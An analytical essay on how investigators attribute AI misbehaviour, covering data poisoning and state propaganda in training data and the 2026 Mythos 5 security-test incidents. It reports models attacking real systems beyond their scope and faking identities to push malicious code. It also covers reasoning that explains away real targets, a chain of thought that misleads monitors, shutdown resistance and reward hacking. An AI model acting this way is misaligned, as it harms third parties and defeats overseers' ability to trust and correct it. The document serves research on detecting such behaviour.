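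The refusals show a trace of political training. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, sometimes described the Falun Gong as "sensitive" and included the possibility that helping might violate policies. It then laid out a detailed plan for the program, but the model still refused. CrowdStrike ran the model without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the weights. But CrowdStrike quotes no similar reasoning about writing worse code.

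CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage, the most alarming explanation, is unlikely. One of its examples, a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, had secret values written into the code and handled user data insecurely. It also wasn't valid PHP, the language requested, so it wouldn't run. A saboteur would presumably want the victim to install the program, so the invalid code is some evidence against sabotage, but it comes from only one program.

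These explanations, along with the innocent web association mentioned earlier, predict different results in new experiments.

| Cause | Harmless but unusual phrases | The model before its political training | Tasks with no security element, with Tibet mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sensitivity | Similar changes | Gap may be present | Quality may change too |
| Association from web text | Gap where web text is similarly hostile | Gap present | Probably worse |
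| Side effect of political training | Little change | No gap | Probably worse |
| Sabotage added in later training | Little change | No gap | Little change |

DeepSeek could run all three tests. Outsiders without the earlier versions of the model could approximate the second. They would take an open model that shows no gap, train one copy on politically approved answers that contain no code, and train another on the same amount of neutral text. They would need about 1,600 independent programs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 23%. If only the politically trained copy wrote worse code for Tibet, they would know that such training can cause the gap, and the side effect would be a much more likely explanation of the gap in DeepSeek-R1.

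The last column separates damage aimed at security from a general loss of quality. This is useful, but it doesn't reliably separate malice from accident, because a careful saboteur could make the model worse at everything, and a developer could discover an accidental side effect and decide to leave it in.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, run from Moscow, that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. They conclude that the network is deliberately infiltrating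 the material that chatbots retrieve, a tactic now called "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of grooming. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, in four runs from Britain and four from Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 disputed the claim or called it unverified, and only four used the Pravda link to support it. The paper attributes the citations to data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that a search turns up whatever else is there.

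The two groups asked different questions. NewsGuard tested 15 false claims, and one of its prompts was "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?", according to *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. The first wording assumes the ban happened, while the second invites a correction. NewsGuard also uses prompts written as if by someone who wants to spread the claim. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts on the grounds that real users include people with an agenda.

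The two studies also counted failures differently. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim, and they criticize NewsGuard for grouping claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged. This difference probably explains less of the gap than the wording does. Among the answers that cited Pravda, 20 presented the claim as unverified or as a matter of conflicting reports. Counting these as failures would raise the 5% only to about 10%, although some answers without a Pravda link might also have to be counted as failures.

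NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts, so nobody else can rerun its audit exactly. It also sells AI companies data for filtering out such claims, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. Both facts are good reasons to want an independent test with the same wording, though neither means the 33% figure is wrong.

### Can the citations distinguish grooming from data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda on all kinds of topics, while data voids would lead to citations only on obscure ones. Three of their questions were about well-covered claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to these questions cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from questions about narrower claims, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

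This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 34 citations came from only five of the 13 questions. The chatbots usually gave the same kind of answer each time they were asked the same question. Microsoft's Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to three of the questions. Five questions drawn at random from the 13 would include none of the three well-covered ones about 20% of the time. The published regression gives p < 0.05 for the effect of narrow questions, but it too relies on repeated answers to the same 13 questions.

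The more serious difficulty is that grooming and data voids can both be real. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, had already blamed voids in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, agrees that chatbots do well on heavily reported events such as the Bucha massacre and badly where coverage is thin, and argues that propagandists deliberately exploit thin coverage. Her example is Jepp Hansen, a Danish fighter pilot and instructor whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine. Danish officials said there was no such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story.

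Any invented event starts out in a data void, because reporters don't write about things that haven't happened. One would therefore expect to find a void around a false claim whether or not anybody had chatbots in mind.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that they would expect a network targeting voids to concentrate on obscure stories, but Pravda mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the topic. This is fair evidence against careful targeting, but weaker evidence against a cruder plan to flood the web and see what chatbots pick up. The researchers accept that they cannot entirely rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids.

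Chatbots with web search can find a Pravda article when the user asks, without having trained on it, and only training on it would count as data poisoning in the sense used here. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia, which is a plausible route into training data. Instead of guessing from the answers, researchers could ask each question with web search turned off. If the chatbot still made the claim, it would have to come from the weights or the question itself, and if it didn't, the claim probably came from the search.

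### What the 2026 tests add

Several groups ran related tests in 2026, but none repeated either set of questions. The closest is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. They asked about each claim twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots fully debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

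The think tank Demos tested five models on material from one sanctioned Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Euronews (2026) reports that its researchers picked 50 claims from ten of the outlet's articles. Miller (2026), who led the work, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the outlet's aim. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used the hardest questions, built from claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated about 70% of these claims, but among the answers that repeated a claim, 60% of Claude's also flagged or contradicted it, compared with only 20% of Mistral's.

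| Test | Questions | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, some put as if true | Repeats the claim, even with a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, well-covered and obscure | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| NPR | 15 claims from three countries, put neutrally and as if true | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
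| Miller | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | Serves the outlet's aim | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, even to rebut it | About 70% |

Some of the variation must come from changes in the models, but the last column can't be read as a trend. Each percentage is an average over questions a researcher chose, and choosing more obscure questions can change it a lot. None of the percentages measures how often ordinary users see propaganda, which would require a sample of the questions they ask.

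NPR's comparison with ordinary search is more informative about the cause. Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines listed them. If propagandists had found a way to fool chatbots specifically, one might expect chatbots to cite such sites more often than the search engines did. But a campaign aimed at search results would affect both, since chatbots also search the web.

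The Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the block. Without the block, 30 of the 34 answers had one of these sites in their search results, and with it only 1 did. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Sadeghi had noticed something similar in May 2025, when some chatbots stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same claims from other unreliable sources. Thirty-four pairs are too few to rule out a real effect, but this is the right kind of experiment. Unlike a count of citations, it can show what the chatbot would have said without the suspect sites, and so what share of the false answers those sites account for.

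### From cause to intent

Outputs can reveal a cause when investigators control what varies. The best demonstration so far is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which traces Chinese state media from the web into models' answers. The researchers had a large training set they could search and a model they could train themselves, both of which the Pravda studies lacked.

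The researchers searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found that about 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. They then gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of this material, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete substantially more.

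To test the effect, researchers gave a small open model extra training on one of three sets of documents: news scripted by the state, unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a smaller effect in the same direction. This comparison separates the effect of the scripted text from that of Chinese-language text in general, much as a neutral training set would in the DeepSeek experiment.

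Waight and colleagues write that no single piece of their evidence is decisive, but that state influence on the training data best explains all of it. They also believe the influence has so far been unintentional. Chinese officials scripted the news to sway readers, and most of the matching documents came from sites that were not known government or news sites, which suggests that other people copied the text around the web. A government's deliberate propaganda can therefore measurably change a model even if nobody meant it to.

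Guessing intent from a model's answers alone can go badly wrong. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared four models built on the same base, including one adapted for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation the least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. Anyone guessing from those answers which side had made which model would have got them the wrong way round.

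NewsGuard has evidence of intent from outside the answers. It cites John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence of what he wanted, but much weaker evidence of what the people who run the Pravda network wanted, unless someone can connect him to them.

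Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, think the Pravda network may have been designed for language models, because its sites have no search function and are unpleasant for people to use. But a cheap automated network would look much the same if its operators only wanted to show their funders a large number of articles. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

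Miller reports that 98% of the Foundation to Battle Injustice's audited pages let AI crawlers take their text without limit. A critic, in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots sometimes go along with the outlet's stories but objects to concluding from this that the websites were deliberately rigged for AI. The strength of the 98% figure as evidence depends on how many ordinary sites are just as open, and a site that sets no rules for crawlers lets them in by default. If 90% of comparable innocent sites did the same, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. Instructions to staff would be far stronger evidence, as would records of operators testing which pages chatbots cite and rewriting the rest to match.

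## How do investigators tell deception from error?

In the DeepSeek and Pravda cases, outsiders had little evidence except a model's answers. Investigators had much more in the summer of 2026, when Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, attacked real people and companies during two sets of security tests. They had complete transcripts, so nobody doubted what the model had done. But its chain of thought often described the targets as part of a simulation, and it was hard to tell why.

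The model may have been wrong, or it may have recognized that the targets were real and written something false that let the attack continue, which would be deception. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both came to favor an explanation between these two, which they call biased or "motivated" reasoning. A model that reasons like this interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task, without necessarily telling a deliberate lie.

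### UK AISI's test

In late July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, practice networks for a model to break into. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

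The fake accounts were an attempt to deceive the maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It is still unclear how to interpret the model's reasoning, which referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

It is also worth asking whether the July test shows anything particular about Mythos 5. Nine of its 43 runs went beyond the intended scope, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), compared with 1 of the 79 runs by other models. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split by chance. If the 10 out-of-scope runs had fallen at random among all 122, the probability that at least 9 belonged to Mythos 5 would be

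[C(43, 9) × 79 + C(43, 10)] / C(122, 10) ≈ 0.0003,

where C(n, k) counts combinations, as before.

This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If only three of the nine runs would have gone out of scope without this help, the same test on three runs against one gives about 0.13, which is weak evidence. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going out of scope. If Mythos 5 got more than its share of those prompts, that would explain part of the gap, though UK AISI says that in some runs the agent went out of scope even with the right instructions.

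UK AISI researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six. No run could inherit accounts from another, so the results are good evidence of a real difference between models, which the July count alone could not provide.

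### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in Anthropic's incidents got online because an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, whereas UK AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped the summer's incidents together even though the failures were different. He said the incidents were alike in that nobody was monitoring the tests.

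Anthropic found three incidents in July and a fourth in August. In each, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt said there was no internet access, but it didn't say which systems were in scope.

Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It read that one of the simulated users would periodically install a certain Python package, whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public package repository. The model registered the name and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new uploads. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

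The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. After the test environment shut down its target, an unreleased research model decided that it was inside a replica of the internet and broke into a stranger's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that the command for doing so didn't work, and eventually broke into a third party's machine.

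### Reading the chain of thought

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were part of the simulation, because that belief appeared repeatedly in their chain of thought. Anthropic withdrew the claim in its September assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed" and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

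One reason for the change was an experiment in which researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command it had run during the package upload, without any context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In its original chain of thought, Mythos 5 had clearly judged only three outputs, or about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

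This rules out the explanation that Mythos 5 couldn't recognize the evidence. It doesn't show that the model was lying, because the original run and the isolated copies had different information. In the original run, Mythos 5 had a prompt stating that it was in a simulation, which gave it good reason to start from that assumption. The copies were also asked directly, while the original model had to raise the matter itself.

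Still, enough contrary evidence should overturn a reasonable starting assumption. If the odds started at 999 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system, the odds would be about even after ten outputs. This calculation assumes the outputs are independent, but a good simulation would imitate many details at once, so the evidence was weaker than a simple count suggests. Even so, Mythos 5 saw far more than ten outputs. It often treated realistic details as proof of how elaborate the simulation was, and reasoning that way, it could not have counted any output as evidence against a simulation.

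Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the package-upload transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the targets as not real. The flag rate rose to about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. But discarding the chain of thought is not a solution either. In the research model's case, the monitor caught the incident because the model had written about the harm, and it flagged nothing when it saw only the actions.

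### Asking the model afterwards

Investigators can also stop a transcript partway through and ask the model a question. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the plan to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero.

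That decline is hard to reconcile with an honest reading of the evidence, which was getting stronger. Other results also suggest that the model's answers were not honest. When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model did admit some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it then denied any risk in 56% of cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

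An answer that changes depending on who will read it is weaker evidence of dishonesty in a language model than in a person, because any change in wording can alter a model's answer, as the DeepSeek case showed. Opus 4.7, for example, answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorization to access the real company's system. It was then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, and it answered every time that the authorization did not. The second answer doesn't establish what the model had believed all along, because the follow-up question may have produced that answer.

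Järviniemi and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes and then often attacked anyway. Only three models showed a clear mismatch between what they said and what they did when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

### Looking inside

Because Anthropic has the model's weights, its researchers could look for signs of doubt that did not appear in what the model wrote. They used two tools on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written description. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word.

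The template lens found slightly more signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment a simulation than in comparable text (11.6% of token positions against 8.2%). In 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment a simulation, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was real. Both results may reflect doubts that the model did not write down, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive because the autoencoder can produce false descriptions and the lens returns only single words.

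The 44 actions would be more informative if investigators knew how often the autoencoder gives the same description when a model really is in a simulation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this null distribution is so difficult to obtain. To measure how often any deception detector is wrong, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they lack such examples. Researchers can tell a model to lie, but that model is following instructions, and a detector that catches it may miss one that misleads people for other reasons. Naturally arising examples are more relevant, but labeling them requires knowing what the model believed, which is what the detector was supposed to determine.

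One reply is to train a model to hide a known fact, so that the right label is certain. Smith and colleagues think such workarounds are worth trying but not enough alone. Another reply is to look for a comparison group within the incident, as Anthropic did with the research model. Among 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target but continued with its task anyway, the autoencoder gave stable descriptions of rationalization in 10. It gave none for answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is better than none, but the two groups also differ in their text. As Anthropic acknowledges, the description "building a justification for continuing" may appear only because the model is writing an argument for continuing.

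### Changing the evidence and running it again

In resampling, investigators edit a transcript, run the model again from that point, and see whether its actions change, so they don't have to rely on its self-reports. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the target was a simulation, stronger evidence that the target was real should have stopped it.

Anthropic tested this when the model was about to commit to uploading the package. Adding realistic details, such as genuine-looking security certificates, raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but made almost no difference to what the model did. The table compares this with the same kind of experiment on two other models.

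| Model | Change to the transcript | Share of reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Details suggesting a real system | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company has existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner on the site forbidding access | 23% |
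| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | None, from the point where it recognized a real company | About 95% |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | 100% |
| Research model | Reasoning that begins by stating that the target is real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 seems to have been mistaken about whether it had permission. It had already written that the company was real, so more evidence of that made little difference, but evidence that it lacked authorization mostly stopped it. Mythos 5 is harder to excuse, because what it said changed with the evidence but what it did stayed the same until the evidence became impossible to explain away. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

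UK AISI's researchers found an even larger mismatch between what the model said and what it did. When a transcript grows too long, Mythos 5 continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited that summary to make it clearer that the GitHub maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even after sixteen edits it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

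These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single clear line was enough, but the line's position may explain much of the difference. In a separate experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An edit to a summary has to keep influencing the model through many turns of further work. The results may also differ because Järviniemi and colleagues counted preparation for an attack as continuing it.

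Resampling has weaknesses too. The edited transcript still contains the model's harmful actions from before the edit, and a language model tends to continue a text as it began. The simulated responses may be unconvincing. Both teams also used language models to classify the results, and UK AISI's team used Opus 5 to grade a group of models that included Opus 5, so shared errors are possible. Anthropic has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, since a grader that is too harsh or too lenient should affect both conditions about equally.

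### Could unclear instructions be the whole explanation?

Researchers used this kind of experiment in an earlier dispute over AI behavior. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, had reported that OpenAI's o3, while working through a set of math problems, sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) pointed out that the model had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

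Palisade replied with more experiments. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. They also found that the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, which supports part of the criticism. Confusion about instructions can explain much of such behavior, but not all of it.

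The tests in the 2026 incidents also left room for misunderstanding. UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and Anthropic's prompts did not define the scope. Misunderstanding explains the behavior of Opus 4.7 well, since it stopped when it received a clear prohibition, but it explains Mythos 5 less well, since that model sometimes went ahead after reading "DO NOT ATTACK". However, this happened in only 3 of 25 runs, and the instruction was in a summary rather than in the prompt, where operators would normally put such a rule.

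### Motivated reasoning or a learned assumption?

Järviniemi and colleagues base their case for motivated reasoning partly on the poor quality of the model's arguments. They asked Mythos 5 whether the GitHub maintainer was real and found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in its answers. The most common, appearing in 90% of the answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be a planted AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Another argument, which was circular, was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the person under attack had to be part of it.

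All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was a simulation, and therefore that the attack could continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so lack of ability is not a good explanation.

One-sided errors can come from a habit learned in training as well as from a drive to finish the task. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That habit would produce errors in the same direction even if the model had nothing to gain from them. Investigators could test for this with an exercise in which concluding that the target is a simulation would end the task. If the model then found bad reasons to call the target real, the habit couldn't explain the error, and motivated reasoning would be the more likely cause.

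Nobody has reported that experiment, but some of Anthropic's results bear on it. When researchers gave the research model unambiguous evidence that its potential targets were real, it left them alone and always began searching for simulated ones. When they offered it an approved way to give up without a penalty, it took the offer every time within four turns of losing its original target. Both results suggest the lack of an acceptable way to stop contributed to the attack, at least for that model.

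Neither team claims to have shown that Mythos 5 knowingly lied in its reasoning. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but notes that some of its answers contradicted one another, so they could not all have been honest reports. Critics had called for such restraint. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at UK AISI, compared research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, with the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into a few striking examples. The paper argued that claims of scheming relied too heavily on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described models in terms of human wants and beliefs that the evidence did not justify.

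The 2026 investigations address some of these complaints. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, both teams compared edited transcripts with unedited ones, and UK AISI's researchers moved from one dramatic transcript to 100 scenarios. The complaint about theory is harder to answer. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed among themselves about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and "motivated reasoning" is itself a term from human psychology. So far there is little reason to treat the term as more than a useful description of a pattern in which evidence changes what a model writes more than what it does.

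### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. If some tasks had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on.

Mythos 5's excuses for misbehavior became less common during training. A classifier flagged mild forms in 3.4% of its training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end, while the rates for three of the other four models stayed roughly flat. The most common form was an argument that the model could ignore a rule because the tests would not check it. The closest match to the incident was a reckless or dishonest act justified by the claim that the environment was a simulation. This appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, mostly in flawed tasks where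 the intended solution was unavailable. The environment was in fact a simulation, and the rate in the flawed tasks also fell during training.

These figures are evidence that training didn't directly reward the behavior, but they don't rule out training as a cause. Anthropic found nothing in training as severe as the incident, and it isn't sure how closely the mild forms it found are related to the severe one. It found no definitive root cause.

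Researchers did run a proper experiment on a possible remedy. They took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its reinforcement learning and trained it with a wider range of alignment environments, which are tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks are impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The researchers then compared this copy with the finished Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios, using a model to score biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

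| Version | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point, midway through training | 6 | 5.2 |
| Finished Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Copy trained with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |

Both versions had the same history up to the fork, so comparing them removes many of the rival causes that complicate comparisons between successive models. The result is good evidence that the additional training reduces biased reasoning in tests like these. It doesn't show where the biased reasoning came from, because training can reduce a problem without reversing its original cause. Anthropic goes a little further and thinks leaving some early environments of this kind out of Mythos 5's training probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

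Another of Anthropic's experiments linked attacks by AI models to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. The researchers built a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of eight released or production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This shows that reward hacking can lead to such attacks. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models, but has not confirmed this for Mythos 5.

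### Why did newer models do better?

Newer Claude models behaved better in both teams' tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In UK AISI's 100 scenarios, the rates of attempted delivery were 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are not comparable between the two tests because Anthropic counted several kinds of harmful action, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them, while UK AISI counted only the last stage of one kind of attack.

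Anthropic credits better training, including updated environments and more alignment training, and the fork provides some support for this. UK AISI's researchers say they can't confidently separate the effect of training from that of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing its behavior. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that they were taking an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organizations, though UK AISI's researchers do not deny that training helped.

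A model that decides its targets are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real life, which makes it look worse than it is. In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. A model can also look better than it is if it recognizes an alignment test and holds back. The two effects don't necessarily cancel out, and nobody knows the size of either. UK AISI's researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated.

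Comparing a model with a copy that received additional training is still inconclusive, because the training might have taught the copy to recognize tests as well as to respect limits. Researchers could check by measuring how often each version mentions being tested and by comparing the two in scenarios that neither recognizes as a test.

Both organizations were also investigating incidents in which they had a stake, and both turned to METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation with access to its staff and transcripts, including those from outside the period of the incidents. When UK AISI's researchers published their findings in October, they were sharing their transcripts with METR for a separate review.

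## How does epidemiology decide to act before a cause is proved?

Anthropic changed its training without finding the root cause of Mythos 5's behavior. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, also often have to act before they have found the root cause of a disease.

Austin Bradford Hill's lecture *The Environment and Disease* (1965) describes a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer and 11 of nasal sinus cancer. At national death rates, there would have been about one death from lung cancer and less than one from nasal sinus cancer. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes.

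Nobody had identified the substance that caused the cancers. Hill had a statistical pattern across a group but no account of how the cancers arose, yet he doubted that any of his listeners would hesitate to accept the pattern as proof of a grave hazard.

### What Hill looked for

Hill's lecture offers nine "viewpoints" for judging whether an association is causal once chance is an unlikely explanation. The table gives one of his examples for each, with a rough equivalent for a misbehaving model.

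| Viewpoint | Hill's example | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer about 200 times as often as other workers | How far the failure rate rises |
| Consistency | 36 studies of two different designs linked smoking to lung cancer | The gap persists with new tasks and new graders |
| Specificity | The nickel workers had an excess of only two cancers | Only the security of the code gets worse |
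| Temporality | Does a job spread tuberculosis, or do infected people choose the job? | The gap appears only after a certain round of training |
| Biological gradient | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked daily | More of the suspect training data produces more failures |
| Plausibility | Nobody in the 18th century could explain the sweeps' cancers | A known effect of training could produce the gap |
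| Coherence | Smoking and lung cancer rose over the same generation | The explanation fits the model's other behavior |
| Experiment | Does disease fall when a workshop reduces its dust? | Failures fall when engineers remove the phrase or the data |
| Analogy | After thalidomide, slighter evidence would do against a similar drug | Researchers have produced the same fault in another model |

Hill believed that none of the nine considerations could settle whether an association is causal, and that none was a necessary condition. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* notes the irony that his lecture became famous as a checklist, which he never intended. Some later writers treat temporality as necessary, and *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* attributes that view to Hill himself. The view is sensible, since a cause can't come after its effect, but it isn't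 in his text.

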